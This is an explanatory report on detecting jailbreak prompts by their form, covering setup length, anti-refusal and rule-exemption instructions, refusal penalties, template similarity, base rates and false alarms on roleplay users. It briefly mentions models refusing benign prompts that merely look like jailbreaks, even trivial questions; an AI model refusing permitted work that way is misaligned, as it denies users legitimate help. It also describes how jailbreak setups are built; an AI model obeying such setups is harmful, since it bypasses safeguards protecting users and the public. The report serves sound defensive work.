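# Detecting jailbreak prompts by their form: long roleplay setups and unusual Unicode characters

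## Jailbreak prompts and what their form can reveal

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a large language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse for safety reasons, such as one for help with weapons or violent crime. Users began to share jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. In its opening example, which is typical, the model refuses a dangerous question asked on its own but answers it in detail when the jailbreak is added.

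Operators of chat services often place a check between the user and the model. Some of these checks examine only the form of a prompt, meaning its length, layout and characters. They run before any system has interpreted what the user is requesting.

### Setup and payload

Since the dangerous question in that example stays the same throughout, a jailbreak has two parts that come apart. The setup prepares the model with a role, rules or a story. The payload is the harmful request itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, write a malicious prompt as exactly this, one string joined to another, though they call the setup an "exploit". A harmless prompt with the same build might run:

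> You are Marta, who has kept a lighthouse for forty years. Marta speaks in short sentences and never steps out of the story. [Several more paragraphs of history and rules follow.] A visitor asks Marta, "How do I bake rye bread?"

Everything before the last sentence is setup, and the bread question is where a jailbreak would put its harmful request. A real jailbreak would also contain rules meant to prevent a refusal. The setup would be exactly the same if the question were about train times instead of bread.

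Many shared jailbreaks end in a blank where the next user types a request, so others can reuse the setup. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in their dataset from 76 setups, which they took from archived copies of a website where users voted on which ones worked. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) similarly treat the hazard (what harm the answer could do) and the attack (how the prompt tries to get it) as independent dimensions when they test models, so any attack can be paired with any hazard.

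### Why the form carries information

A plain harmful request usually fails. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with eleven known attacks, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective. Attackers therefore have a reason to add something to a request, and what they add depends on the weakness they target. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) cite two such weaknesses from earlier work: conflicts between a model's safety objectives and its other capabilities, and inputs unlike those the model met in training.

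An attacker who exploits the conflict between helpfulness and safety has to persuade the model to take on a role where answering seems to be its job, which often takes a long prompt. An attacker who relies on unfamiliar input changes how the request is written. Changing the spelling or characters may also hide a word from a filter that searches for it. Both methods give the prompt features that a short program can measure.

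Reuse also helps defenders, because a rule that recognises a reused setup covers every request that users attach to it. In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues published about a million conversations from a free ChatGPT service and reported that many of the jailbreaks in them were exact copies of texts circulating online.

It is harder to say how much of the problem such rules can address. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gives one indication, from a red-teaming challenge in which participants deliberately tried to break a model. It reports impersonation or a fictional scenario in 696 adversarial dialogues, 51.0% of the total. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family of techniques, at 9.4%. Some participants succeeded by just asking, which leaves no unusual form for a check to detect.

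In a large study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with normal conversations on a dozen measures of complexity. They found almost no difference, with a mean effect size of 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1. Length in words was one of the few measures that differed even slightly. The result is a good reason to distrust general measures of complexity, but it provides little evidence about prompts that open with a scripted role, because the study sorted conversations by the toxicity score of the text. That method counts a crude one-line message with no setup as a jailbreak attempt and may miss a long, polite setup.

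The more serious limit is that form is evidence of an attempt to steer the model, which people do for many reasons. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers may train their models to reject prompts that look like jailbreaks, even when the content is benign. Three of the five larger models in their test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Refusals triggered by form could explain this, but so could other factors, including real robustness and errors by the automated judges.

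### Three kinds of check

A structural heuristic is a rule that scores a prompt by its form. It might count the words before the first question, or look for code points (the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters) from two alphabets in one word. It ignores the request by design, so Marta's prompt gets the same score whether the visitor asks about bread or poison. Wang and colleagues say that rule-based checks in general need few resources and are easy to interpret, but miss techniques that don't match a pattern someone has already written.

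Computing a statistical score requires a language model but no definition of harm. The most common score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores higher than fluent prose. Perplexity filters work well against attacks in which a program searches for a string of near-random tokens and appends it to the request. Wang and colleagues describe the method as limited to attacks of that type. A jailbreak written as a story about a lighthouse passes the filter if the prose is fluent.

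A semantic classifier is a trained model that labels a prompt by its meaning or apparent intent. It is meant to judge the payload regardless of the setup, but its labels also depend partly on wording, because it learns whatever features separate its training examples. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) lists false alarms by filters that are themselves large models, on terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party" in historical or medical discussions.

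What a classifier was trained to detect also matters. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran existing toxicity detectors on real chatbot prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.5% of the jailbreaks, while a small model they trained on prompts from the same chatbot flagged 83.5%. The tools are old now, but the reason for the gap still applies. A jailbreak setup can consist largely of harmless text, which gives a detector trained on insults little to flag.

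### Error rates and precision

Four quantities describe how any of these checks performs. The detection rate is the share of jailbreaks that the check flags (papers also call it recall or true-positive rate). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate prompts that it flags. Neither depends on how common jailbreaks are. The base rate is the share of all prompts that are jailbreaks, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are jailbreaks. The first three fix the fourth:

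precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all traffic made up of correctly flagged jailbreaks. The denominator adds the share made up of wrongly flagged legitimate prompts. When jailbreaks are rare, 1 − base rate is close to 1, so the false-positive rate, even if small, applies to nearly all traffic.

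### A base rate to calculate with

The base rate of jailbreaks is the hardest number for outsiders to get, because privacy restrictions keep researchers away from the large providers' traffic. Piet and colleagues produced an estimate incidentally while collecting legitimate prompts for their dataset from WildChat, which they knew also contained jailbreaks. To remove these, they ran each prompt through Mistral, an open-weight model, used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag toxic answers, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts behind those answers. They found 54 jailbreaks, leaving 19,650 benign prompts, so the base rate was 54 / 19,704, or about 0.27%.

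This figure is rough, and the traffic dates from 2023. The count is probably too low, because human readers never saw jailbreaks that failed against Mistral or whose answers the moderation tool let through. With a count of only 54, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.21% to 0.36%. WildChat was also free and required no account, and at least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of its user turns, so a company help desk would presumably see fewer jailbreaks.

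WildChat's publishers made a count of their own, which points upward. Zhao and colleagues searched the full collection for the seven most prominent jailbreak templates:

| Template | Occurrences | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 |

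The seven templates occur 9,845 times in total, but Zhao and colleagues do not state the unit. If an occurrence is a turn (one message and its reply), the templates make up 0.37% of 2.64 million turns; if it is a conversation, they make up 0.95% of 1.04 million conversations. Both figures exclude jailbreaks that used other text. Just 211 people used the top template nearly four thousand times, about eighteen times each, so a few enthusiasts can greatly change the base rate of a small service. Several of the template names suggest that the payload was often erotica. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, lists entertainment and curiosity about boundaries among the common motives for jailbreaking.

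Other estimates are higher, mostly because they measure different things. Lin and colleagues labelled 1.75% of 10,166 prompts to a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot as jailbreaks. Those prompts come from two weeks in spring 2023, and the team added part of the set later to enrich its test data. Creo and colleagues' toxicity rule flags 110,229 of 2.2 million conversations, or 5.0%. Shen and colleagues report that 9.28% of prompts posted on sharing sites are jailbreaks, but people go to those sites to look for jailbreaks, so the figure doesn't measure how common they are in chatbot traffic.

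*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest jailbreak defence flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run. This figure cannot serve as a base rate for jailbreak attempts, because the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the flags include both caught attacks and false alarms. But since nearly all traffic is legitimate, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%.

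For want of anything better, 0.27% will serve as the illustrative base rate from here on.

### What a flag is worth at that rate

If 270 out of 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a check that detects 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate prompts will flag 243 jailbreaks and 997 of the 99,730 legitimate prompts. Its precision is therefore about 20%, meaning that about four in five of the 1,240 flagged prompts are legitimate.

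The choice of base rate matters a good deal here. The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the rest.

| Source of the base rate | Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | 0.27% | 20% | 71% |
| Zhao and colleagues, if per turn | 0.37% | 25% | 77% |
| Zhao and colleagues, if per conversation | 0.95% | 46% | 90% |
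| Lin and colleagues | 1.75% | 62% | 94% |
| Creo and colleagues | 5.0% | 82% | 98% |

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of a jailbreak in the traffic multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. If 0.27% of prompts are jailbreaks, there is one jailbreak for about every 369 legitimate prompts. The check above has a ratio of 90, so it produces about 90 right flags for every 369 wrong ones. Raising its detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 20% to 21%, while cutting false positives to a tenth would lift it to 71%. A designer should therefore usually work on reducing false positives first.

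The same arithmetic applies to published detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes for someone else. Its best fine-tuned detector has a precision of 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an attack, but the same detector's precision falls to 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. Those figures imply that the detector is about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless prompt, which would give it a precision of roughly 17% at the base rate used here.

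False-positive rates are as open to doubt as base rates, because they depend on which legitimate prompts the tester chose. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary agent runs and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that work from a model's internal activations. They set each threshold to allow 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, then switched to prompts from real users. For one detector, the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it guarded. On Llama-2 it was 23.6%, with a detection rate of 96.5%. At a base rate of 0.27%, that increase from the planned 5% would reduce precision from about 5% to about 1%.

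## Measuring a long roleplay setup

A rule for detecting roleplay setups has to measure a prompt's form numerically. It can count words, search for particular kinds of instruction, or compare the prompt with a list of known jailbreaks. Each of these features reflects something the setup does for the attacker.

### Length and the share before the request

The easiest feature to measure is the prompt's length in tokens, the word fragments a model reads. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can count them almost instantly. Attackers write long setups because they need to fit in a character, a list of rules and a few sample answers. Different tokenizers give different counts for the same text. A tokenizer built mainly for English splits Russian or Chinese into more tokens, so the same cut-off is stricter for users of those languages.

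The setup share describes how a prompt divides its text:

setup share = tokens before the request / all tokens in the prompt

When a 555-token setup precedes a 20-token request, the setup's share of the prompt is 555 / 575, or 97%. A question with no setup has a share of zero. A high share means that the user wrote nearly all of the prompt to prepare the model.

Finding where the request begins is hard. A crude rule, such as taking the last paragraph or the last sentence with a question mark, fails when the user asks first and pastes a document underneath. Piet and colleagues instead used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a few hand-made examples. It returned the prompt with a placeholder in place of the request, plus a separate copy of the request, so that either output could be used to correct a mistake in the other. It was 95% accurate, but did worse on prompts that contained nonsense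 text. They ran it only on prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged, because their full procedure costs too much to run on all traffic.

### Instructions inside the setup

The most widespread family of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found, which they call "Basic", mostly just tells ChatGPT to play another character and repeats that this character need not follow the rules. The attacker wants a refusal to look like a break in character. A detection rule can look for a phrase that assigns a role, a recurring name, and a nearby statement that the developer's policies don't apply. Any roleplay prompt may contain a role and a name, so the statement of exemption is the most informative of the three. Trained classifiers seem to pick up similar wording, since *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) lists references to company policy among the terms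 typical of jailbreaks.

Many setups also forbid refusals or warnings, or order the model to invent an answer when it doesn't have one. A rule can count the sentences that combine a word such as "never", "must" or "always" with a verb for refusing, apologising or warning. Those three words are among the most characteristic of several large prompt families in Shen and colleagues' data, but they are also common in ordinary instructions, so the rule must also check for the verb.

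Some setups reward the model for staying in character or penalise it for leaving. The most typical prompt in the "Basic" family gives the character points and deducts some for each refusal, so refusing looks like losing a game. A program can search for a number near a word such as "points" or "lives", and then for a verb of gaining or losing. Identifying who gains or loses is harder but important, as the example at the end will show.

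Prompts in the "Opposite" family demand two parallel answers, one from a role that replies normally and one from a role that always contradicts it. The model can refuse under one role's label and still be told to comply under the other. The visible sign of this form is a pair of labels, each with its own description of how the answer should sound.

Phrase searches like this can be fairly accurate and still miss most jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues used one while cleaning a collection of prompts that internet users had marked as jailbreaks. After removing about a thousand explicit stories, they searched the rest for stock phrases, such as a request to confirm that the model has understood. The search returned 318 prompts, and they confirmed 223 of them (70%) as reusable jailbreaks by reading them. They then labelled the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand and found another 715, so the phrases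 had caught 223 of 938 (24%). The team did not intend the phrases as a detector, and the 70% would not hold on a live service, where nearly all prompts are legitimate.

When matching word patterns is too imprecise, a language model can score each feature of a message and a simple classifier can combine the scores. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) does this with four linguistic features of messages sent to a medical training chatbot. Several standard classifiers performed well on the scores, and the paper concludes that jailbreak attempts and legitimate messages were close to linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the four scores would be nearly enough to tell them apart. A reader can also see which feature caused a flag. However, the method requires a model call for every message, and it was tested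 on a medical training exercise, which has a much narrower range of legitimate messages than a general chatbot.

### Closeness to known templates

Since users copy setups from one another, a check can also ask how far a prompt is from one already on file. The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

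similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

"Bread" becomes "broad" with one substitution, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Unrelated English texts rarely score near zero, because they use the same letters with similar frequency.

Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks in their collection and linked those with a similarity above 0.5. They then applied the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 families.

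A live check would compare each incoming prompt with every template on file and keep the highest similarity. It should search for the stretch of the prompt that best matches each template, because comparing whole texts lowers the similarity when the user adds a lot of text. Suppose a template has 2,500 characters and a user adds a request of 100. The edit distance between the whole texts is 100, and the similarity is 1 − 100/2,600, or 0.96. If the user instead adds 3,000 characters, for example by including a document, the similarity drops to 1 − 3,000/5,500, or 0.45, even though the template is intact.

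The standard algorithm fills in a grid with one cell for each pair of characters. For the shorter prompt above, that is 6.5 million cells per template, or about 850 million for a file with one template from each of 131 families. A fast first pass that looks for shared word sequences can reduce the file to a few candidates.

Such a file stays useful for longer than one might expect. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. These small families lasted 42 days on average, and two accounts shared them. The larger ones lasted 208 days and spread through 24 accounts and seven sources. New families reached Reddit or Discord 23 days earlier on average than prompt-sharing websites, so a defender can find them sooner there.

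Unpublished prompts are a bigger gap. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakHunter* that malicious users often keep successful jailbreaks private. Their tool helps an analyst search chat logs for these by comparing messages with 666 published jailbreaks, both by meaning and by shared tokens. Comparing by meaning can find a variant of a known template that edit distance would miss, but a person still has to decide whether the match is a jailbreak.

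### Shared jailbreaks in 2023

The best-known figures on length come from Shen and colleagues' collection of 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The 1,405 jailbreaks among them averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as the regular prompts, so the regular prompts averaged about 370. Jailbreaks also tended to grow longer from month to month. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues interpret these peaks as users adding text to get past new safeguards.

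Prompt length varies widely between families. "Basic" prompts had a mean length of 426 tokens, while "Advanced" prompts, which combine several tactics such as a pretend developer mode and false claims about recent events, had a mean of 934. Across the eleven largest families, the means ranged from 328 to 1,122 tokens. Five were below the overall average of 555, so a cut-off set at that average would miss the typical prompt in those families.

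Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven families and found that longer jailbreaks did not clearly work better. The rank correlation between length and success was 0.156, with a p-value of 0.257. This is weak evidence either way, because with 55 prompts only a correlation of about 0.27 or more would reach the usual significance level. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025) reports that success rose with the number of characters for every model it examined. But it also names wording and sentence structure as influences, and longer prompts usually differ in those too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Very long setups can also fail. Piet and colleagues found that some nearly filled the context window of Mistral, the model they used for testing, which then produced little or no output.

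The length of a roleplay setup may indicate that someone put work into it, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the setup is.

### Length in real chat logs

Creo and colleagues found almost no differences in chat logs, which is much less encouraging. They divided a sample of 103,981 conversations into normal conversations, unsuccessful jailbreaks and successful jailbreaks, then compared each pair of groups on twelve measures. Only three of the 36 comparisons had an absolute Cliff's delta above 0.15, and they call differences below that level negligible. All three were between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations, and the largest was a delta of 0.20 for length in words.

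Cliff's delta compares every member of one group with every member of the other:

δ = share of pairs in which the first is larger − share in which the second is larger

Suppose two jailbreak messages have 60 and 200 words, and five normal ones have 20, 40, 90, 150 and 300. The 60-word jailbreak is longer than two of the normal messages and the 200-word one is longer than four, so the jailbreak is longer in six of the ten pairs and shorter in four. Delta (δ) is the difference between those shares, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, which is the published value. In general, a random member of the first group exceeds a random member of the second with probability (1 + δ) / 2, counting ties as half. A successful jailbreak is therefore longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

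With such a small difference in length, a length threshold would be of little use. If the logarithms of the lengths follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a common approximation for text lengths, then a delta of 0.20 places the two averages about 0.36 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of normal messages would then detect only about 2.5% of the jailbreaks. At the base rate of 0.27% used so far, precision would be about 0.7%.

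The other two differences probably add little information. Successful jailbreaks had less varied vocabulary (δ = −0.18) and scored lower on a measure based on file compression (δ = −0.16). Creo and colleagues found that both measures fall as texts get longer, so all three results may largely reflect length.

### Reconciling the two results

Shen and colleagues' ratio of 1.5 and Creo and colleagues' 60% come from different comparisons. Shen and colleagues compared jailbreak templates with other prompts that people thought worth sharing. Those regular prompts are also long and polished, and many set up a role, so the ratio may understate how much a template stands out from everyday messages.

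The chat-log study's toxicity labels group pasted setups with short crude requests, and the study measures each turn separately. If a user pastes a 900-word setup and follows it with ten brief requests, the jailbreak counts as one long message and ten short ones. Both choices would make a real difference in length between templates and ordinary messages look smaller. The difference in statistics also matters, because a few very long prompts can raise a mean by half while barely changing how often a prompt from one group is longer than a prompt from the other.

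Neither study compares the length of templates with that of ordinary user messages, a comparison that a filter designer needs. A rough substitute is to compare Shen and colleagues' average with the user message lengths that Zhao and colleagues report for two large chat collections, though the token counts may come from different tokenizers.

| Collection | Mean user message (tokens) | Standard deviation | Position of a 555-token prompt |
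|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 296 | 1,609 | 0.16 standard deviations above the mean |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 143 | 3.4 standard deviations above the mean |

The average template looks like an outlier in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public site for trying out models. It looks unremarkable in WildChat, although a few enormous messages inflate that standard deviation and the typical message is probably far shorter than 296 tokens. In a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations, 62% of opening prompts asked for creative writing or similar assistance. A length cut-off copied from one service to another could therefore have a very different false-positive rate. A designer should set the cut-off using percentiles from the service's own logs.

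### Newer data and its limits

Piet and colleagues' 2025 dataset comes closest to the missing comparison because it contains both relabelled templates with payloads and ordinary WildChat prompts from the same months. However, they used it to train detectors on whole prompts, so the error rates don't show how much length or a persona contributed. Anyone measuring individual features with this data should also account for repeated setups. The 76 setups from the voting website appear about 39 times each on average, so a rule that recognises one popular setup detects dozens of prompts. To estimate how well the rule would work on unfamiliar setups, a tester has to keep all copies of each setup together in either the training data or the test data.

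Because the attacks and harmless prompts come from different sources, a detector can also appear to recognize attacks when it has learned the style of each source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, one detector scored 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the score fell to 0.912. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

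Simple features carry the same risk. Piet and colleagues added a short connecting phrase before the payload in many prompts to make their two jailbreak sources more alike, and a rule could end up detecting that phrase. Sources can also differ widely in conversation length. In Creo and colleagues' data, two collections from the same hacking convention, a year apart, differed in length by a delta of −0.45, more than twice the gap between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations.

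It is unclear whether setups have grown shorter since 2023, though their writers had reason to change them. Shen and colleagues reran the large families' prompts on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and found that average success had dropped from 68.5% in March to 10.3%. With many of these setups, the model would not even answer what 1 + 1 is, and the researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard aimed at the setups themselves. Piet and colleagues found that jailbreak wording drifted over the same year. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Creo and colleagues found that the complexity of user messages in WildChat stayed stable over time, but almost all of those messages are normal, so the average could hide a change in jailbreaks. None of these studies tracks the length of shared templates beyond December 2023.

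The evidence on setups that unfold over several messages is just as thin. Jin and colleagues interviewed four specialists, who named such jailbreaks as a difficulty because each step depends on the model's previous reply. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten, so many are long enough to contain such a setup. But Piet and colleagues left multi-turn jailbreaks out of their dataset, so its error rates don't cover them.

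A check that scores each message separately can miss a roleplay setup spread over five messages. Joining all the user's messages before scoring means the check can detect text that exempts the model from its rules or forbids it to refuse. However, token count is no longer a useful signal, because any long conversation will exceed the limit.

### Two prompts scored on the same features

Two invented prompts show which features help detect a jailbreak. The first is a jailbreak template of 560 tokens. It introduces a named character, states five times that the developer's rules don't bind this character, and uses four sentences to forbid refusals or warnings. The character starts with points and loses some for each refusal. The model must give two labelled answers, one ordinary and one unrestricted. The request takes up the last 18 tokens.

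The second sets up a tabletop game in 640 tokens. The model plays Ilse, a game master who runs an adventure in a flooded city. Ilse must never refuse a player's plan outright and should instead decide what the player must give up to carry it out. The player's character starts with twelve hit points and loses them in fights. Each reply has two labelled parts, the story and a record of the dice rolls. In the last 20 tokens, the player tries to open a cellar door.

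| Feature | Jailbreak template | Tabletop game | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 560 | 640 | No |
| Setup share | 97% | 97% | No |
| Named persona | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persona exempt from the developer's rules | Yes, five statements | No | Yes |
| Instructions about refusing | Four | One | Partly |
| Points or penalties | The model loses points for refusing | The player's character loses points in fights | Only if the rule identifies who loses, and why |
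| Two labelled answers | Ordinary and unrestricted | Story and dice rolls | Only if the rule reads what each answer is for |
| Similarity to the closest known template | 0.71 | 0.24 | Yes |

A simple rule might give one point each for more than 500 tokens, a setup share above 90%, a named persona, any instruction about refusing, any points or penalties, and two labelled answers. Both prompts would score six out of six. The likeness is plausible, because Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks are close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, and the characteristic words of one large family of jailbreaks include "rpg" and "player".

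A stricter rule would count only features aimed at the model's own safeguards. It would give one point each for an exemption from the developer's rules, an instruction not to refuse, a penalty on the model for refusing, a second answer without restrictions, and a similarity of at least 0.5 to a known template. Under this rule, the jailbreak scores five and the game scores one, for Ilse's instruction about the player's plans. If the jailbreak resembled no known template, it would still score four.

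A threshold of three separates this pair comfortably, but it would miss a new setup in the "Basic" style that has only an exemption and a ban on refusing, which scores two. A threshold of two would catch that setup but leave the game one point away from a false alarm. The game would then be flagged if a pattern wrongly matched Ilse's hit points as a penalty on the model.

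## Whom a roleplay or length rule wrongly flags

Ilse's players are one of several groups whose ordinary prompts look like jailbreak setups. Each group tends to trigger different features on the checklist, so a designer who knows who uses a service can predict many of the false alarms before testing.

### Writers, players and companion users

A novelist who wants help with chapter twelve may paste character sketches, a summary of the first eleven chapters and a page of style rules, then ask for one scene. The token count and setup share will be as high as in a typical jailbreak. The exemption feature is the most informative on the list, but it can also wrongly flag fiction, because many fictional characters disobey rules. If the novel is about a ship's computer that ignores its makers' safety rules, the prompt contains a name, a role and a statement that the rules don't apply. A pattern that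 searches for those three things close together will match whether the exempt party is the ship's computer or the model.

Players of text games mostly trigger the features for points, labelled answers and instructions not to refuse, as Ilse's prompt did. They tell the model not to refuse because a narrator who keeps stopping to object ruins the game.

A companion character is a persona that someone talks to over weeks or months as a friend, partner or confidant. Its setup usually contains a name and a biography, and it may tell the model to stay in character and never mention being an AI. That last instruction closely resembles a jailbreak's ban on warnings. Companion apps also tend to resend the setup with every message, because the model keeps nothing between requests, so a false alarm on the setup recurs at every turn. If the rule wrongly flagged 1% of harmless setups, one user in a hundred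 would be unable to use the character at all.

### Trainers, developers and people with long documents

A bank might train its staff with a simulated caller who tries to get them to reveal a customer's details. The prompt says that the caller must never apologise or admit to the fraud, and that the trainee loses points for each detail given away. These instructions match the features for refusals and penalties, and because the subject is fraud, even a check based on meaning might flag the prompt too. A teacher who asks for two labelled answers, one for each side of a debate, triggers the feature designed for the "Opposite" family.

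Developers often ask a chatbot to improve a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. A system prompt consists almost entirely of a role and rules, so its setup share is close to 100%. It may also require the model to refuse legal questions and always warn users about scams. The refusal feature would count these instructions as signs of a jailbreak even though they demand refusals and warnings, so the rule must also check for negation.

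People who paste long documents trigger only the length features, but there are many of them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic. Writing accounted for 24% of messages in mid-2025, and about two thirds of writing requests asked the model to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise work on text the user supplied. That is roughly one message in six, though many of the supplied texts are probably short emails.

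Requests sent through a programming interface are longer still. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic at OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to more than 300 models. The average prompt there grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, nearly eleven times the average length of the 2023 jailbreaks. Most of the growth came from programming, where prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, while prompt lengths in other categories changed little. A length cut-off based on the 2023 jailbreaks would flag much of a programmer's normal work.

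Checking for similarity to a known template, which looked like the safest feature in the last section, can also flag people wrongly. A moderator or security researcher may paste a well-known jailbreak to ask what it is meant to do. The text matches the template, but the user isn't attempting a jailbreak.

### How much use is roleplay

Three usage studies from 2025 give some idea of how many people a roleplay rule would affect.

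| Service | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Messages about games and role play | 0.4% |
| Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | Conversations for companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% |
| Open-weight models through OpenRouter | Tokens in the roleplay category | About 52% |
| DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter | Tokens in roleplay, casual chat and entertainment | Often over two thirds |

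The shares for the two general assistants are small, but the totals are very large. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 0.4% is about 10.5 million. Most of these are presumably turns in an ongoing game, because Chatterji and colleagues classified each message using the ten before it as context. They counted fiction writing separately.

The figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which started from about 4.5 million conversations. Before counting, the researchers removed requests for stories and fictional dialogues, which they describe as a major use of Claude. They kept a roleplay conversation only if the user had sent at least four messages, so the count misses anyone who gave up after an early refusal. The share also reflects Anthropic's training of Claude to discourage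 romantic and sexual roleplay, which made up less than 0.1% of conversations.

OpenRouter's 52% is not directly comparable, partly because it counts tokens. If a game has a setup of 600 tokens, each of 20 exchanges adds 100, and the app resends the whole conversation every time, the model handles 33,000 tokens, as many as in 330 separate exchanges of 100 tokens. The category is also broad. Across all models, roleplaying games account for nearly 60% of its tokens, resources for writers for 15.6% and adult content for 15.4%. OpenRouter assigned these categories with an automatic classifier that read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample. In a long setup, that text describes the character, so a jailbreak that opened with a persona could also count as roleplay.

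Comparing models within OpenRouter avoids the difference in units. Programming and technology make up more than 80% of the tokens that go to Claude models, and roleplay makes up very little. DeepSeek's models show almost the opposite pattern. The share of roleplay evidently depends a great deal on the type of service and the choice of model.

None of the three studies covers a platform built for chatting with characters, and Anthropic warns that patterns may be very different on such platforms. If every conversation on a service starts from a character profile, nearly all prompts must include a scripted role.

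### Why one threshold cannot serve both kinds of platform

A rule's overall false-positive rate is a weighted average of its rates on different kinds of legitimate prompt:

overall rate = roleplay share × rate on roleplay + (1 − roleplay share) × rate on everything else

Suppose a rule wrongly flags 10% of legitimate roleplay prompts and 0.1% of other legitimate prompts, and detects 90% of jailbreaks. The next table shows the results for three services, all at the 0.27% base rate used so far. The middle row uses OpenRouter's token share as a rough stand-in for a share of prompts, and the 95% in the last row is an assumption.

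| Service | Roleplay share | Overall false-positive rate | Precision | Wrong flags per right flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.4% | 0.14% | 64% | 0.6 |
| Mixed service | 52% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 22 |
| Character platform | 95% | 9.5% | 2.5% | 39 |

The same rule works quite well on the general assistant but is useless as a reason to block prompts on the character platform. To bring the character platform's false-positive rate down to 0.14%, its operator would have to raise the threshold until the rule flagged only about one legitimate roleplay prompt in 700, instead of one in ten, and it would then miss many jailbreaks. If the general assistant adopted that threshold too, it would also detect fewer jailbreaks, while its false-positive rate would fall only from 0.14% to 0.10%.

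A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide unfair treatment within a service. On the general assistant, roleplay prompts are 0.4% of legitimate traffic but receive 29% of the false alarms, and one in ten of them is flagged. It is better to measure the rate separately for each large group of users, or at least for each product.

### Jailbreaks and games on a map of meaning

Shen and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks are also difficult to detect by meaning, because they resemble regular prompts. They represented each prompt with an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then reduced each list to two numbers, using a method that tries to keep close neighbours together, and plotted the prompts. Most of the jailbreaks lay near regular prompts that the plotting tool summarised with the words "game", "player", "user"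 and "story". The researchers read those regular prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character.

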